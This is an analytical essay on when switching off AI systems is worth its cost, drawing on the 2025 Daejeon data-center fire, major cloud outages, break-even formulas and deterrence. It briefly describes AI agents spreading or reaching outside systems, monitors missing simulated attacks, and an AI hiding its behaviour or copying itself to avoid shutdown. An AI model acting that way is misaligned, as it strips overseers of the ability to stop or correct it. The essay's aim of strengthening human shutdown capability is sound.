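Reporting would also have to be fast. *AI Models Are Escaping Their Cages* describes a bill in the US Congress, the AI Incident Reporting Act, that would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches or safety incidents to the Commerce Department. In RAND's exercise, the discovery that the agents had spread worldwide came seven days after the first attack. A report that took the full seven days might arrive too late to contain the incident, though it could help officials prepare for the next one.

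To shut down many sites, officials would need legal authority in every country involved and a way to reach the staff at each site without relying on the Internet. Gruetzemacher adds that essential services need enough backup to survive the shutdown, because leaders are more likely to order one if they know people will still have food, medicine and electricity.

He also warns that turning everything back on could restart the AI. He recommends bringing systems back in a restricted "safe mode" while technicians check them. In the worst case, people might have to leave networks disconnected indefinitely or replace the computers, and he expects they would be strongly tempted to reconnect too soon.

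## What switching off costs, and whether the threat is believed

Officials who can switch off an AI still have to decide whether the danger justifies the harm a shutdown would do. No country has switched off all the AI its economy uses, so the best evidence about that harm comes from large computer failures.

### The fire at South Korea's government data center

On September 26, 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire at the Daejeon headquarters of the agency that runs the South Korean government's computers. The fire burned for nearly 22 hours before firefighters put it out. It took 647 systems offline, including 436 that served the public, according to The Korea Times (2025). Officials later raised the total to 709.

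The South Korean data-center fire destroyed 96 systems. Staff shut down the other 551 as a precaution, according to MLex's *South Korea scrambles to restore core government systems after data-center fire* (2025). About 85 percent of the initial outage was therefore deliberate, so the outage is unusually good evidence of what an AI shutdown might be like.

People could not use their mobile identity cards or the government's main online portal. The outage also disrupted postal deliveries and the website where families book cremations. Civil servants lost their email and used private messaging apps instead. Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days* (2025) also describes complaints from companies that depended on the government's procurement system.

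Recovery was slow. By the morning of October 2, the government had restored 110 systems. It had restored more than half of the affected systems after three weeks and 89 percent after five. The last systems came back on December 29, and the government announced full recovery the next day, 95 days after the fire. An official weighing a shutdown should therefore count the weeks it takes to restart systems as well as the hours or days when the AI has to be off.

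The fire also destroyed G-Drive, where 125,000 officials stored their work. The government had no backup of the drive's 858 terabytes, according to Asia Business Daily's *We Will Accelerate Recovery... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost* (2025). The interior ministry believed that final reports survived in another system, but drafts and working files did not. Cutting the power would not normally destroy data like this, but wiping or replacing computers to get rid of an AI could cause a similar loss if nobody had a clean copy.

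### What large outages cost

There are published loss estimates for three failures of commercial systems. On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to TechTarget's *Cloud outages expected to be the new normal in 2026*. On October 20, 2025, a fault in Northern Virginia disrupted Amazon's cloud service, AWS, for more than 15 hours. On November 12 and 13, 2026, Microsoft's email, meeting and office services failed worldwide for about a day.

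Parametrix, which sells insurance against such outages, estimated the first two losses in *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) and *AWS us-east-1 Outage* (2025). Anderson Economic Group, an advisory firm, produced the Microsoft estimate. CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026) reports it alongside the firm's figures for a halt to US flights that same November and the 2003 blackout.

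| Event | Whose losses | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Fortune 500 companies except Microsoft | $5.4 billion |
| AWS, 2025 | US companies | $500 million to $650 million |
| Microsoft, 2026 | Employers and users worldwide | About $7 billion |
| Halt to US flights, 2026 | All affected | $1.9 billion |
| Northeast blackout, 2003 | US and Canada, direct losses only | $10.7 billion, adjusted for inflation |

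These estimates are rough. The analytics firm CyberCube estimated insured losses from the AWS outage at $38 million to $581 million (Insurance Journal, 2025). Insurance also covers only a small part of the damage. Parametrix expected insurers to pay no more than 10 to 20 percent of the CrowdStrike losses.

The cost depends heavily on who loses service. Parametrix estimated that CrowdStrike's failure cost the average large airline $143 million and the average large manufacturer $6 million. Health care companies lost the most in total, $1.9 billion, and that figure leaves out any harm to patients. Losing even one site can disrupt essential services. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a cable fault cut the utility supply to one of Google's data centers in London, and banks, courts and hospitals had problems for about six hours.

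The company that supplies a service bears little of this cost. Judson Althoff, who runs Microsoft's commercial business, said the November outage could cost the company nearly $500 million in revenue, as Zoller and Stephan (2026) report in *Microsoft-Aktie versucht sich an leichter Erholung*. Microsoft will also owe some customers credits. But if Anderson's estimate is right, everyone else lost at least ten times as much. An AI company deciding on its own whether to shut down would bear only a small share of the cost of doing so, and of the harm from any catastrophe it failed to prevent, so it could shut down too readily or not readily enough.

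A planned shutdown should do less harm than an accidental outage of the same size, because people can save their work and move patients or passengers first. But most of these outages lasted a day or so, and customers could switch to other tools. In November, people who couldn't send email phoned instead. If a shutdown covered several AI companies at once, many of those substitutes would be unavailable too.

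### When a shutdown is worth its cost

A shutdown is worth its cost if

p × e × L > C

where p is the probability of a catastrophe if nobody acts, e is the chance that the shutdown averts it, L is the loss the catastrophe would cause, and C is the cost of the shutdown. The break-even probability, above which officials should act, is therefore

C / (e × L)

Suppose L is $1 trillion and a shutdown has a 50 percent chance of working. If the shutdown costs $5 billion, roughly what CrowdStrike's failure cost the Fortune 500, the break-even probability is 5 / (0.5 × 1,000), or 1 percent. If it costs $100 billion, the break-even probability is 20 percent. The table also includes a shutdown with a 10 percent chance of working.

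| Cost of the shutdown | Break-even if it works half the time | Break-even if it works one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | 1% | 5% |
| $20 billion | 4% | 20% |
| $100 billion | 20% | 100% |
| $500 billion | 100% | Never worth it |

A switch's unreliability and its cost therefore compound each other. If an AI spreads while officials wait for better evidence, and e falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the break-even probability doubles. Waiting makes sense only if they expect to learn enough to justify that increase.

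The length of a shutdown matters just as much. If every day without a service cost $7 billion, as Microsoft's outage did, and the service took 95 days to return, as in Daejeon, the total would be $665 billion. In practice, the daily cost would fall as systems came back and people found other ways to work, though it could rise if hospitals or factories ran out of supplies.

The rule is also hard to follow politically. If officials always acted at a probability of 1 percent, about 99 of every 100 shutdowns would stop an AI that was never going to cause a catastrophe. The public would see the cost each time but seldom a benefit. Officials who know this will probably wait for a much higher probability than the formula requires.

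They also have to estimate p from imperfect warnings. Scribner reports that when Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each ten times, the monitors never caught 20 of the attacks and caught only eight in all ten runs. A lack of alarms from monitors like these would be weak evidence that an AI was safe.

A loss of $1 trillion may be far too low for the worst cases. If L were $100 trillion, about a year of the world's economic output, even a $100 billion shutdown would break even at a probability of 0.2 percent. This is a good reason to act early against a threat to everyone, but it also lets a speculative danger justify almost any shutdown, because nobody can reliably tell a probability of 0.2 percent from one of 0.02 percent. For the largest losses, the decision depends less on C than on whether the evidence for p is reliable.

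### How dependence raises the bar

These figures can change even if the breaker and the person holding the key stay the same. Opening a breaker that costs society $5 billion to open this year may cost $100 billion in the future. If the other numbers stay fixed, officials who would have opened it at a 1 percent risk should then wait until the risk reaches 20 percent.

Dependence on computers is growing. A survey for the software company Splunk estimates that outages cost the world's 2,000 largest companies $600 billion a year, up 50 percent in two years, according to Help Net Security's *Downtime has become a $600 billion business problem* (2026). Splunk sells tools for preventing outages, so it benefits from high estimates. If the cost of an AI shutdown grew at the same rate, it would rise from $5 billion to $100 billion in about 15 years.

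A German survey from July 2026 suggests that a shutdown would affect companies unevenly. A cloud outage would paralyze almost half of the companies, but only 9 percent would have to stop work immediately, according to *Cloud-Ausfall würde fast jedes zweite Unternehmen lahmlegen* (2026). Most of the others would have at least some time to activate an emergency plan.

Growing dependence doesn't always weaken the case for a shutdown. An AI that runs more of the economy can also do more damage, so L may grow along with C. If both double, the break-even probability stays the same. That probability rises most for systems that are very useful but whose worst failures are limited. It may fall for an AI that gains dangerous abilities faster than people come to rely on it.

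Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe how people can lose practical control of a system they still formally control. An organization may have the legal authority and physical access to stop the system, but hesitate because it has no workable alternative. They argue that the useful test is whether people could take the work back, and that independent fallback systems, retained expertise and tested handovers make this easier. Their paper is a conceptual analysis and doesn't measure how much any of these would help. But the Daejeon fire supports the point about alternatives, since some of the systems that stayed down had no substitute.

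### Why a costly threat may restrain nobody

A shutdown can also work as a threat. A regulator might hope that a developer will follow safety rules because it fears disconnection. The developer has to believe the regulator would go through with it, however. If it gains g by breaking a rule, would lose s in a shutdown, and thinks the regulator will act with probability q, the threat restrains it only if

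q × s > g

Suppose skipping a safety test would earn the developer $1 billion and a shutdown would cost it $5 billion. The threat of a shutdown will deter the developer only if it sees more than a 20 percent chance that the regulator will act. Now suppose hospitals and banks rely on the developer's AI, so a shutdown would cost the public $100 billion. One skipped test is unlikely to raise the risk of a catastrophe to 20 percent, so the developer can reasonably expect the regulator to do nothing.

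This gives developers a reason to make their AI hard to switch off. A company could offer its AI cheaply to hospitals, power companies and the military, partly to win customers and partly because those customers would oppose a shutdown. Their opposition would protect the company even if it hadn't planned for it. After the military began using Grok, the Justice Department argued that national security required keeping the power on at Colossus II.

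Smaller penalties can be more believable. When California banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, passengers could still take slower routes or other taxis, so the disruption was small enough for the state to carry out the ban. An AI regulator could similarly stop a company from adding customers or releasing new models before threatening to disconnect existing users.

The same reasoning could apply to an AI only if it anticipates being shut down and changes its behavior to avoid that. If such an AI concluded that people depended on it too much to switch it off, the threat would no longer restrain it. Even if it believed the threat, it might respond by hiding its behavior or preparing copies of itself elsewhere. An actual shutdown doesn't depend on what the AI believes, so a breaker could stop even a system that had never considered being shut down.

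States can also threaten one another's AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a country seeking dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and that fear of sabotage could restrain everyone. Such a threat is in one way easier to believe than a government's threat against its own data centers, because most of the immediate harm would fall on the other country. But that country might retaliate, and the damage would be hard to confine to one project.

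Hendrycks and colleagues recommend putting AI infrastructure far from population centers. This would reduce the harm to people nearby but would not protect those who use the AI remotely. They also expect AI to become increasingly integrated into the economy. If people could no longer separate it from power, payments and medicine, sabotaging a data center would mean attacking those services too. A government would then have more reason to hesitate, so its rival would have less reason to believe the threat.

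A government or company can make its threat to stop an AI system more believable by deciding in advance when it will act. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for suspicious agent activity works this way, because responders pause the activity by default and nobody has to argue for stopping it. Scribner reports that OpenAI eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Automatic shutdown is sensible for an internal test, where a false alarm wastes some computing time. If a false alarm could stop a hospital's systems, the company would need to switch those systems to an alternative before shutting the AI down.

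### What the pauses of 2026 show

In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work after their agents reached outside systems during tests and training. OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

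After another incident in September, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. According to the Wall Street Journal, it also shelved a model planned for public release in October.

The companies made these decisions themselves, and the main losses were time and computing power. Leaving a gigawatt of computers idle for two weeks would cost about $380 million to $460 million, based on Thomas's estimate of what AI data centers earn. The real cost may have been lower, because a company can use idle computers for other work.

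In a stronger example, Anthropic cut off models that customers were already using. On June 12, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It restored access on July 1, the day after the government lifted the order.

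This shows that a government order can take an AI away from every customer within hours. But Appwrite's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 access suspended* (2026) reports that Anthropic had released the models only two days earlier and that its other models stayed available. Customers had barely begun to depend on the suspended models and could go back to what they had used the week before. The June suspension and the later pauses cost little compared with the outages in the table. They are good evidence that developers will stop training and testing, and will withdraw a new product when ordered to, but much weaker evidence that anyone would switch off an AI that hospitals and banks had used every day for years.

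### Shutting down only part of a system

The most direct way to lower the cost of a shutdown is to stop fewer systems. Suppose a full shutdown costs $100 billion and has a 50 percent chance of averting a $1 trillion loss, while stopping only the most dangerous models costs $10 billion and has a 30 percent chance. The partial shutdown breaks even if the probability of the loss without a shutdown is 3.3 percent, compared with 20 percent for the full shutdown.

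Officials should also compare the two options with each other. Going from a partial to a full shutdown costs another $90 billion and adds 20 percentage points to the chance of success. That extra step is worth taking only above

90 / (0.2 × 1,000) = 45 percent

Between 20 and 45 percent, a full shutdown would be better than doing nothing, but a partial one would be better still. These figures are invented, and they assume that officials know which models are dangerous and can stop them separately. If either assumption is wrong, the partial shutdown's chance of success could be close to zero.

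A partial shutdown can also spread by accident. During Microsoft's November outage, some email servers failed routine health checks and dropped offline. Their work moved to the remaining servers, which then became overloaded as well, according to Chicago Crusader's *Microsoft restores Outlook, Teams after daylong global outage*. If officials close k of n equal sites, each running at a share u of its capacity, the load on each remaining site becomes

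u × n / (n − k)

If ten sites were running at 70 percent of capacity and two were shut down, the other eight could take over their work by running at 88 percent. Losing three would leave the rest full, and losing four would require the rest to run at 117 percent. Before closing that many, officials would therefore have to tell companies which customers to drop.

### Deciding which services come first

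South Korea already had a list of this kind, which sorted government systems into four grades and gave priority to services affecting public safety, property and economic activity. The table shows how many systems in each grade were working again three weeks after the fire. The counts come from Asia Business Daily's *Half of NIRS Fire-Disrupted Systems Restored... 21 Days After Incident* (2025), and the totals for each grade are calculated from the article's percentages.

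| Grade | Systems restored by October 17 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First | 31 of 40 | 78% |
| Second | 41 of 68 | 60% |
| Third | 146 of 261 | 56% |
| Fourth | 139 of 340 | 41% |

The list clearly affected the order of recovery, but recovery was still slow. The last of the 40 most important systems returned on October 31, five weeks after the fire. A hospital can't wait that long, so a list for AI emergencies should identify which services to keep running as well as which to restart first.

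Exempting a service from a shutdown could leave the dangerous AI running, because it might be on the same computers. Essential services would therefore need separate hardware that technicians could check quickly. Companies would also have a strong incentive to get their products exempted. A government could limit this by exempting particular functions, such as dispatching ambulances, instead of whole companies or data centers.

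### Spare capacity and rehearsals

Backup systems would have made the Daejeon fire much less serious. Only 28 of the 647 systems had a backup server ready to take over, and none of the 96 that burned did, according to Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025). The government had planned to open a dedicated backup center by 2012, but it still wasn't working when the fire broke out, partly because of budget problems, according to an editorial in Financial News (2025). After the fire, the National Assembly approved 343 billion won, roughly $240 million, to improve disaster recovery and begin moving out of the aging building.

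For an AI shutdown, the backup also has to be different from the system it replaces. A second data center running the same model protects against a fire, but officials who distrusted the model would have to switch off both. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly distinguish redundancy that keeps essential services going from extra copies that make a dangerous process harder to stop. An older model, ordinary software or a paper procedure might work less well but be much safer to rely on.

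Simple substitutes can work well. After the fire took down South Korea's system for reporting infectious diseases, the country's disease control agency used a telephone hotline for the most urgent cases and had online forms ready for the others within a day. For a group of common diseases, the forms recorded 3,913 cases, compared with 4,098 in the official record compiled afterward. But the forms ran on commercial cloud services, which a broad AI shutdown might also interrupt. During the Microsoft outage, British health facilities went back to paper records and a financial company confirmed share trades by fax, according to *Над 7 млрд. долара щети* (2026).

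Rehearsals would show which substitutes work. A company could switch off one AI service for an hour on a quiet night, move its essential users to the fallback, and record what failed. It could then try a longer stop during the day. Each test would replace some of the guesswork about C with a measurement and make a later threat to use the switch more believable. The delivery of emergency orders is worth testing early, because the November outage affected OpenAI and Anthropic as well as governments, and an order sent by email might not have arrived.

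Preparing for a shutdown can be worth a lot of money even if officials seldom order one. Suppose backups and rehearsals would cut the cost of a shutdown from $100 billion to $20 billion, and the chance of needing one is 1 percent a year. The expected saving is $800 million a year. In the earlier example, the preparation would also lower the break-even probability from 20 percent to 4 percent, so officials could act on much weaker evidence of danger.
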